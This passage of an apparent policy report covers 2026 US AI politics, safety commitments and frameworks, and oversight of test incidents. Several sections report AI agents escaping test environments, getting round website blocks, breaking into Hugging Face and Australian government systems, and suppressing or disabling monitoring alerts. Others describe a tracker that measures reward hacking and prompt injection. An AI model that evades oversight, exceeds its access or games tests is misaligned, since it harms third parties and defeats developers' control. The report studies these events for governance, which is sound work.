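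The industry side had far more money in reserve. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had raised over $100 million by June. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), two opposing groups, Defending Our Values and the Guardrails Alliance, had less than $1 million between them in July. By the autumn, Citation Needed had counted $37.3 million in spending by the Leading the Future network. Technology investor Marc Andreessen had given $12.5 million in a single day. The true totals are higher, since both networks include a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. These sums also leave out lobbying, which Wei's interviewees thought mattered most once a bill had text to change.

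Primary wins are weak evidence of what campaign money achieved, because a group that wants friends in Congress has good reason to support candidates who were going to win anyway. Candidates backed by both sides mostly won their party primaries, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by then, 25 had won, one had lost and two were still awaiting their primaries. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only one.

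New York's 12th district was a better test because both networks fought over it. Leading the Future opposed Bores, and Public First's groups spent heavily to support him. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June, but Axios warned against reading the result as a simple victory for industry money. Fortune concluded that AI companies got very little in return for their spending across 35 elections.

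The campaign may also have worked against its sponsors. Axios observes that the industry's spending made AI more visible to voters. An industry that benefits when few people pay attention to how it is regulated has a lot to lose from that visibility, even if its preferred candidate wins.

### The November result

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. AI featured in many campaigns, and Claims Journal noted before the vote that candidates from both parties were running against its expansion. But the result doesn't show what voters thought of AI policy, because people were about three times as likely to name inflation as a priority as they were to name AI.

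The election still changed AI policy. Sixteen days later, Representative Lori Trahan switched her FRONTIER Act to floor preemption, which leaves stricter state laws in place. The switch moved Congress further from the single national framework that Leading the Future had campaigned for. It also brought the bill closer to public opinion, since 70% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents wanted states to keep some power over AI. Policy moved towards the public partly by accident, because voters who cared mainly about prices elected a party that was also less willing to override the states.

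### Four provisions from draft to law

Votes and donations show who tried to influence policy. To find out who succeeded, it helps to follow particular provisions.

| Provision | What the public wants | What companies wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | 86% want a guaranteed off switch (AI Policy Institute) | OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required it | Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 left the duty out |
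| Outside review | 89% want it before release (Verasight) | OpenAI supported audits and federal testing by June 2026 | California and New York dropped compulsory evaluation; Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028 |
| Liability | Unclear | Technology companies lobbied against it | SB 53 lost its liability provisions |
| Federal override of state laws | 16% would bar states from regulating AI (AI Policy Institute) | OpenAI and Leading the Future want one federal framework | Congress refused twice in 2025 |

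The dates weaken the case that the public clearly lost on the off switch. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but the institute asked its question in June 2026, when models were far more capable, and 86% might not have given the same answer two years earlier. Companies also weren't the only ones who thought the bill too burdensome.

The gap between opinion and law is larger for outside review. Nine in ten people want independent experts to examine a powerful model before its release, but no American law requires it. Illinois came closest, but its auditors will check once a year whether a company has complied with the law, so a company could release several models between audits.

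Legislators in California and New York weakened their bills as the bills progressed. But the laws mostly became stricter from state to state. New York set a shorter reporting deadline and higher penalties than California, though it omitted whistleblower protection, and Illinois then made audits compulsory. If companies controlled the process, they should have been able to stop New York and Illinois from going further than California.

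Some changes helped companies and also improved the law. When New York's legislators dropped the draft's reference to distilled models, the developers of those models benefited, but the public lost little because the rule would soon have become outdated. Counting every deletion as a concession to the industry would overstate companies' influence.

The companies lost badly on preemption. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* says people widely saw the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation as a win for AI firms. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, as did attorneys general and state legislators from both parties, before the Senate removed it. This is the clearest case of policy following the public over an organised industry, although state officials were also defending their own powers and might have fought just as hard if the public had been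 indifferent.

The 16% figure also overstates the public's hostility to the industry on preemption. Half of the AI Policy Institute's respondents wanted states to act until Congress passes federal rules, and only 20% wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely. Many people might therefore accept a federal law that replaced state ones, as OpenAI proposes, if it were strong enough. They object to removing state rules without replacing them.

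### What businesses tell regulators

Federal agencies often invite written comments before they issue a rule or guidance, and those comments become public. Tran and colleagues used these comments for their November study. They searched the Federal Register for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "frontier model", got 208 results, and kept the 40 that were strongly related to AI and had led to a published response. Those 40 had attracted 13,698 comments. The researchers removed short attachments, duplicates and mass mailings, which left about a fifth of the comments.

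They then used a language model to find every citation in each comment. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 out of 1 against hand-labelled passages, depending on the kind of citation. The researchers sorted the commenters into six types and compared the types statistically, allowing for comment length and for differences between organisations and topics.

Comments from universities, civil-society groups and governments contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and businesses relied mostly on websites. The researchers point out that this is at odds with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy.

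Trade associations cited laws and other legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, and government documents about twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies writing informally and associations arguing in the terms that agencies use. If so, the businesses' own comments understate how much legal material the industry as a whole gives to regulators.

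Commenters of every kind also cited themselves. Thirty-eight organisations, a twentieth of those in that part of the study, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen of them were civil-society groups and ten were businesses. An agency that relied on these comments would hear from a few organisations about their own work, but most of those organisations wouldn't be companies.

These findings don't show whom the agencies listened to. Many of the proposals never became rules, so the researchers had no outcome to measure. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Other researchers they cite, including Susan Webb Yackee, found that businesses had more influence on final rules than other commenters did, and a company may have that influence even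 if agencies rarely cite its comments.

The study is even less informative about ordinary people. The comments the researchers removed included 10,452 attachments of less than two pages, four-fifths of them written by individuals. Removing these was reasonable in a study of citations, since short letters rarely contain any, but it means the findings compare organisations with one another rather than the industry with the public.

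### What this evidence can prove about capture

None of the four provisions meets all three requirements of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture: evidence of what the public interest is, evidence that policy moved away from it, and evidence that the industry contributed to that move.

If the public interest means what people consistently ask for, the evidence is strongest for outside review before release. A critic who defines it as welfare would also have to show that such reviews prevent enough harm to justify the delay. California and New York dropped compulsory evaluation, but it isn't clear that companies made them do it. Legislators might have dropped it to win votes, or because they doubted there were enough competent evaluators.

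Technology companies lobbied against the liability provisions in SB 53 and the legislature then removed them, a sequence consistent with industry capture. But Fox didn't mention liability in its questions about AI, and few voters are likely to have a view on who should pay when a model causes damage. A critic who wanted to show that the removal hurt the public would therefore have to argue from how liability affects companies' behaviour, rather than from majority opinion.

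The industry's intention is easiest to prove for preemption. Fox News quotes a strategist for Leading the Future as saying that the network supports candidates who want a national framework. The public's opposition to an outright ban on state laws is well documented. But Congress refused to pass such a ban, so this was at most a failed attempt at capture.

First drafts are a poor baseline because legislators often ask for more than they expect to get. A bill that is cut back before it reaches the governor may still end up roughly where its sponsor hoped. California and New York moved towards the industry from their first drafts, but their final laws still moved policy towards the public, since neither state had any rules for frontier models before 2025.

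Federal inaction is the hardest case for the capture theory to explain. Congress's inaction and Trump's preference for self-policing both benefit companies that want to avoid mandatory testing. But OpenAI and Leading the Future want a national framework, which only Congress can pass. Without one, they face three state laws and the prospect of more.

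## Whether AI companies keep their safety promises

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so federal policy depends heavily on companies' promises. A promise is a test of a company only when keeping it is expensive. A developer that promises to publish its test results loses nothing if the results are good. But if it promises to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready, and a competitor is about to release something similar, it could lose a large part of the market by keeping that promise.

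A company can also avoid breaking a promise by wording it so loosely that nothing would count as a breach, or by rewriting it before it starts to matter. Anyone who looks only for broken promises will therefore miss much of the problem.

### The White House Accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It is one page long. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* sets out its four layers of controls and audits:

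1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

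The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord contains no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise it, and doesn't require anyone to publish the audits. It also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor. Trump called it "morally binding". He expected the companies to be "policing each other", because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

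In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies for the US government objects that the Accord's signatories only "believe" each company "should" take the four steps. The official argues that a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken a promise worded this way. This is mostly right, but the Accord's closing lines are firmer. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it.

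The companies made a promise, but the Accord gives nobody a way to enforce it. General law might help a little. If a company falsely claimed that an auditor had approved its controls, the Federal Trade Commission could accuse it of deceiving customers. A company that skipped the audit and said nothing about it would be much harder to pursue.

On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed some dates, which CNA (2026) reports.

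| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have any standards for the auditors to check. This could work if the auditors help improve the standards, but otherwise they might have little to measure in a first audit. The companies still face no penalty for missing a deadline, and the board review is only an aim.

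The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify" the four steps in law over time. Some members of Congress want to go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model.

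### What was already company practice

Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to independent evaluators before they signed, as Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The other signatories had promised much less. Many developers had internal safety teams, according to Crowell & Moring.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (late 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies, including all six that later signed the Accord. Three of their criteria are close to the Accord's second, third and fourth layers. The table gives the scores of the five signatories that build the leading models.

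| | Internal audit | Outside audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |

If the companies keep to the Accord, it should therefore change the most at Google, Meta and xAI. It would add something even at Anthropic, whose framework at the time promised a yearly outside review of whether staff had followed procedures, but not of whether the procedures worked. The scores cover only what the companies had published, and some may have been doing more in private.

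### Scoring the 2023 commitments

The Biden administration also relied on promises, obtaining eight commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023 on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company scored a point for each question where its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had kept its promise.

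The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

The 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their models. A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some of the 11 also build few models of their own. Except on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their commitments. The scores don't show whether a company broke its promises or kept them without saying so, or what the companies would have done without any commitments.

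Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor them. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such a commitment, on what they have done about each part. The Accord does not require such a report.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest current rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mostly from public sources, and five also answered a survey. It grouped the evidence into 37 indicators across six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The overall grade is an average across the six areas.

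| | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | Not rated | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The panel thought the industry's efforts there were "entirely inadequate".

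Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One indicator in the index is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could therefore keep all its promises and still lose marks for disagreeing with that statement. Mistral complained that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

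The grades are most useful for tracking a company over time, since the institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition. They predate the July break-in at Hugging Face, so they can't reflect how OpenAI dealt with it.

Stelling and colleagues used a stricter and narrower test. They scored the text of each company's framework against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Comparing a young industry with nuclear power may be harsh, so they also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median.

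Both ratings put Anthropic first, but they aren't fully independent. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did their work, and also used SaferAI's evidence. A rating of a framework's text also covers only what a company has promised, which may have little to do with what it does.

Tests of the models themselves avoid that problem. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker, launched by the start-up Gray Swan in December 2026, that rates how AI models behave as agents. One test measures how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. In another test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material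 that the model had to read. They succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. A single grade for Google would hide that it had the safest model on one test and one of the worst on the other.

### Rewriting the promise

The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. The best-known change is Anthropic's. Its original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its AI advanced too fast for its safety procedures to keep up, regardless of what anyone else did.

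Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause on its own. It instead has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", and it provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned a lot about the policy's shortcomings in two years and wanted to make its decisions more transparent. According to PC Gamer's blunter account, the company's reason was that pausing is pointless when everyone else is racing ahead.

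That reason is serious, because if a careful company stops and its competitors carry on, the world gets AI built with less care and the danger arrives at about the same time. A company that no longer intends to keep a promise should also say so openly, as Anthropic did.

But other people had relied on the old promise. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. They had told the critic to hold the company to it. The competitive pressure was also predictable, since it was the reason for making a binding promise in the first place. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the old policy with getting Anthropic to build stronger safeguards and OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, but he thinks Anthropic changed the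 requirements when they became inconvenient.

xAI weakened a smaller promise in 2025. In February of that year, its framework committed the company to having outside experts attack its safeguards to find weaknesses. The August version said only that "we may also provide vetted and qualified external red teams" with unredacted copies of its publications. Reading documents is a poor substitute for testing a system. Stelling and colleagues note that some companies made changes like these without a clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a retreat from a sensible correction.

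California's SB 53 does little to stop this, because it penalises a large developer for breaking its framework but lets the company rewrite the framework first, as long as it publishes its reasons. The law also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, since the Attorney General could enforce any firm commitment. Companies can also protect themselves with vague wording. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause.

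### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Within weeks of dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic kept a different promise at considerable expense. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without restriction. The company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and lost its Pentagon contract.

In March 2026, the Pentagon went further and designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". According to Ramos in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, the Pentagon usually reserves that label for foreign organisations it considers a threat to national security. Anthropic sued to overturn the decision.

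This is strong evidence that a company will sometimes accept a loss to keep its word. But the limits were narrow. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic among the companies that once banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Reporters later asked Amodei whether Anthropic's model had played a part in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the US campaign against Iran. He said that he did not know how the military had used it, and that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. If a company doesn't know what its customer did with a model, it can't be sure that the customer stayed within the limits.

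Keeping the two promises also had different consequences for Anthropic. Refusing the Pentagon lost the company one important customer, but it could keep developing new models. A long pause would have put its place among the leading developers at risk.

Some people will doubt that a company should have been able to refuse, since voters elect a government to decide how to defend them and nobody elected Anthropic. Ramos, a former UNESCO official, thinks public institutions failed, because a private company should never have been the one insisting on basic ethical limits. On either view, whether the company kept its promise is a separate question from who should have made the decision.

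### OpenAI's halted release

On 28 September 2026, the day before the Accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Nautilus' *Morally Binding AI Safety Pledge Mocked* identifies the model as GPT-6.1 Astra. According to AP, Sam Altman told CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

Holding back a finished model is expensive, because the company has already paid to train it and earns nothing from it, and OpenAI did so without a legal order. But it was under unusual pressure, with its agents' break-ins in the news and its president due at the White House the next day. By early December, OpenAI was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The episode shows that the company will give up a release and a couple of months of sales when it is under national scrutiny. It is unknown whether it would do so under less scrutiny,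 or for a year.

OpenAI has also partly kept a promise Altman made in September to give outside evaluators lasting access to the company. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* that by December OpenAI had announced it would allow at least some form of such access.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (AP, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

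The three reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the evaluation group METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine concern. Either way, the case matters for other promises because outside evaluators depend on employees to explain what test results mean and which questions to ask. Employees will be less helpful if they think they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly.

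Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's framework 25% for encouraging people to speak up, because it mentioned a whistleblower policy but didn't commit the company to avoiding retaliation. Anthropic made that commitment and scored 90%. SB 53 protects staff who report dangers to the authorities, but it may not cover staff who talk to METR, which is a private organisation.

### What a board can enforce

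When a safety promise becomes expensive, the company's executives decide whether to keep it, and only the board can overrule them. Directors usually answer to shareholders, who may prefer profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to give some of this power to people with other priorities.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, so they don't profit that way from a hasty release. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it disclosed a special share held through a company owned by its seven co-founders. Fortune explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's seats. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for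 90 days.

Public shareholders therefore have almost no means of forcing Anthropic either to abandon a costly promise or to keep one. The trust's power is also indirect. Under the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic consulted the trust about policy changes and sent it reports on new models before their release, but the trust had no veto. If the board approved a dangerous release, the trust could elect different directors, but by then customers might already be using the model. This structure didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause.

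A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, subject to conditions. These allowed the foundation's safety committee to halt a release and required the directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety questions. Because the foundation is a charity, state attorneys general can go to court if its directors neglect its purpose.

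The OpenAI Foundation's interests are less separate from OpenAI's than the interests of Anthropic's trustees are from Anthropic's, because the foundation held about a quarter of OpenAI's shares after the restructuring. The foundation's committee also has to learn about a problem in time to act on it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results, but the company's leaders can make decisions without the group, and the Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to end that power.

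Legal authority may not be enough for a board to control a company. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A board that wanted to stop a profitable model today would face the same pressure from staff whose shares are now worth far more.

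The Accord's board committees will be even weaker at some companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any director on its committee.

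## How oversight performed when AI agents escaped tests in 2026

Directors and safety teams can stop a dangerous model only if they know what it is doing. In mid-2026, at least two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not know that AI agents they were testing had reached the internet and got into computers belonging to other organisations, including a software platform and an Australian government agency. Nobody reported an injury, but within a few months the incidents tested the companies' own monitoring, new reporting rules in California and Europe, an enforcement office in Brussels that had only just gained its powers, and the older laws that apply to any business.

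Four cases have the fullest public record.

| Incident | When | Who found it | Which authorities the company told | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face | July, over about two and a half days | Hugging Face | European Commission, before OpenAI went public | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations | By late July | Unclear | European Commission, before Anthropic went public | 30 July, from Anthropic |
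| OpenAI models enter Australian government sites | June | OpenAI, in mid-August | Australian officials, on 10 September | 23 September, from the prime minister |
| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki | From the spring | Unclear | European Commission, by 7 September | By early September |

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion itself. OpenAI confirmed its part five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, which isn't long for a company to work out what its software has done. More worryingly, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days afterwards, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

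The state filed that complaint in November, and no court has yet tested its allegations. The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents acted together after leaving a research environment that should have contained them. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts the number at about 700. The state also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

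OpenAI may not be unusual in this. The evaluation group METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

State officials reacted quickly once the news was out. By 4 August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird had told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such attacks. Eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California for stronger rules.

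### Anthropic's three unnamed organisations

On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had got into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) explains that the models should have been working in a simulated environment, but a configuration mistake at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, gave them a real internet connection. The models therefore didn't have to break out of the test environment to reach the companies.

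The two companies therefore needed different safeguards. A stronger test environment might have contained OpenAI's agents, while Anthropic needed someone to check its partner's settings. Many plans for AI governance, including the Accord, depend on outside evaluators, and in Anthropic's case an outside firm made the mistake.

By late September, Anthropic had still not named the three organisations, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). So outsiders can't ask them whether they had noticed the intrusion or how soon Anthropic told them. Regulators knew slightly more than the public. The day after Anthropic's announcement, European Commission officials said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after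 rogue AI agent hacks*.

### The Australian government sites

The Australian breach came before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI didn't notice it for about two months. In June, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which its agents looked up answers to questions about Australia. When government websites blocked some of their requests, the agents found ways round the blocks. They reached non-public files linked to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and wrote files to an internal server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave this account on 23 September. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) describes the breach as probably the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent.

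OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old test records because of Hugging Face. The review also turned up breaches at the Victorian Department of Health and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. In a fourth case, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, OpenAI decided that its agents had probably seen only public information, so the case didn't meet OpenAI's standard for disclosure.

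Accounts differ on how sensitive the Medicare data was. Smalley and Greig write that the portal contained private information, and California's complaint mentions foreign government databases that store sensitive health information. Albanese called the portal a public site with non-sensitive statistics. OpenAI said the agents had accessed aggregate health figures and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence that they had accessed patient records.

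These accounts can be reconciled, because a system can store private records that an intruder never opens. Albanese had reason to reassure the public, but he was openly angry with OpenAI and had little reason to protect it. He and the company agree that nobody has found evidence that the agents accessed personal information. The forensic investigation was still going on when he spoke, so that could change.

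OpenAI told Australian officials about the breaches on 10 September, about four weeks after discovering them, in an email to a general government inbox. Albanese told Sam Altman that this had taken "way too long". OpenAI said it had wanted to give a full account and needed time to investigate. On 29 September it apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI's public statements make the delay look worse. On 9 September, its chief global affairs officer called for a duty to notify victims promptly. By then the company had known about the Australian breaches for about four weeks, and it wrote to the Australians the next day. On 16 September, OpenAI published a disclosure framework in which it promised to favour openness "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The public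 learned of the breach a week later from the prime minister.

Reporting deadlines like those legislators have written wouldn't necessarily have helped Australia. New York, for example, will give developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state's own officials. The three American laws require a developer to tell the authorities, but not the organisation whose computers its model entered.

### Why California's law did not require a report

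SB 53 was the only American law on frontier models in force that summer, and California said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the law's threshold. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A break-in that injures nobody and costs a few million dollars to clean up is far below that.

The rule on models that deceive their developers comes closer, but it applies only outside a test designed to provoke deception, and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July models were in a security test, which wasn't obviously designed to provoke deception, and a two-day attack by hundreds of agents arguably shows a higher risk of catastrophe. But a model can escape without deceiving anyone if nobody is watching it closely, and by the state's own account, OpenAI's oversight was poor enough that the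 agents may not have needed to deceive it.

A later discovery fits the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did so by deceiving the company and this raised the risk of a catastrophe, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the state. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so outsiders have no right to see whether OpenAI filed one.

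The New York and Illinois laws will not close this gap when they take effect in January, since they use the same four categories with shorter deadlines. OpenAI's own proposed amendment would go further by covering attacks that could compromise another organisation's confidential information. It would probably have covered Hugging Face, and it might have covered the Australian portal, depending on whether internal file names count as confidential. It would almost certainly not cover a wiki that anyone can read.

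### What Europe counts as a serious incident

On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about the dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring and filled with their own messages. OpenAI filed the report even though it may not have been required to.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Article 3(49) defines these incidents by the harm they cause. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, compares the wiki incident with the listed harms and finds that it fits none of them easily. Nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and messages on an abandoned website fall far short of serious damage to property.

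Hennis, who writes for a compliance consultancy, suggests why a company might report anyway. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a cautious company loses less by filing one. OpenAI had also just said publicly that it needed to disclose more, and relying on a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. The Commission would not say when the report arrived or under which article OpenAI had filed it. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly. Without the filing date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

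Unlike the Act, the Code also tells companies to take account of *near misses*, events that could have become serious incidents but didn't, when they look for risks in their models. Some near misses should make a company reassess its whole safety framework or update its report on a particular model. The wiki could easily count as one. However, companies have to report only serious incidents to the AI Office, so without a voluntary report the Office might have learned about the wiki only by asking.

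The attack on Hugging Face fits the European rules better. Signatories of the Code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI informed the Commission before 21 July. The officials who confirmed this gave no date, so it is unclear whether the company met the deadline.

### Does the research exemption cover internal testing?

All four incidents involved models that their developers were testing or using for research. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. If that exclusion covers a company's internal tests, the Act didn't apply when the incidents happened. Several lawyers interpreted the exclusion this way in October, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

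Article 55 gives the Commission's side a good reply. It requires providers to assess and reduce the risks that come from *developing* their most powerful models as well as from selling them, and the word "developing" would have little effect if everything before a sale were exempt. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the Commission's plans who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this reading, the Commission can ask whether a company that already sells powerful models in Europe foresaw that its tests could harm outsiders, and what it did about that risk, without regulating the tests themselves.

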